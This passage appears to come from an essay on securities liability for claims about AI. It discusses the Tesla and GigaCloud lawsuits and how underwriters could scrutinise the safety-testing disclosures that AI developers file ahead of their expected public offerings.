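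Tesla shareholders sued over statements more like safety-testing claims, alleging that the company and Elon Musk had exaggerated how safe and capable its self-driving technology was. A federal judge in California dismissed their complaint in 2024 but allowed them to amend it. Because they sued for fraud, they had to allege facts suggesting that the defendants knew the statements were false or were reckless about whether they were true.

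Buyers in a public offering do not have that burden under Section 11. GigaCloud, an online marketplace for furniture and other large goods, said in its offering documents that it used AI in its logistics, and buyers alleged that it did not. In January 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed their fraud claims but let their Securities Act claims over those statements proceed.

Other AI companies may soon have to write similar statements. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, would go public before Anthropic, and that OpenAI would publish a registration statement by the time Anthropic priced its shares. An underwriter could compare how these companies describe their tests. If one reported a far lower failure rate than its competitors, she would have the same reason to ask questions as the banks that saw WorldCom's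 unusually low line costs.
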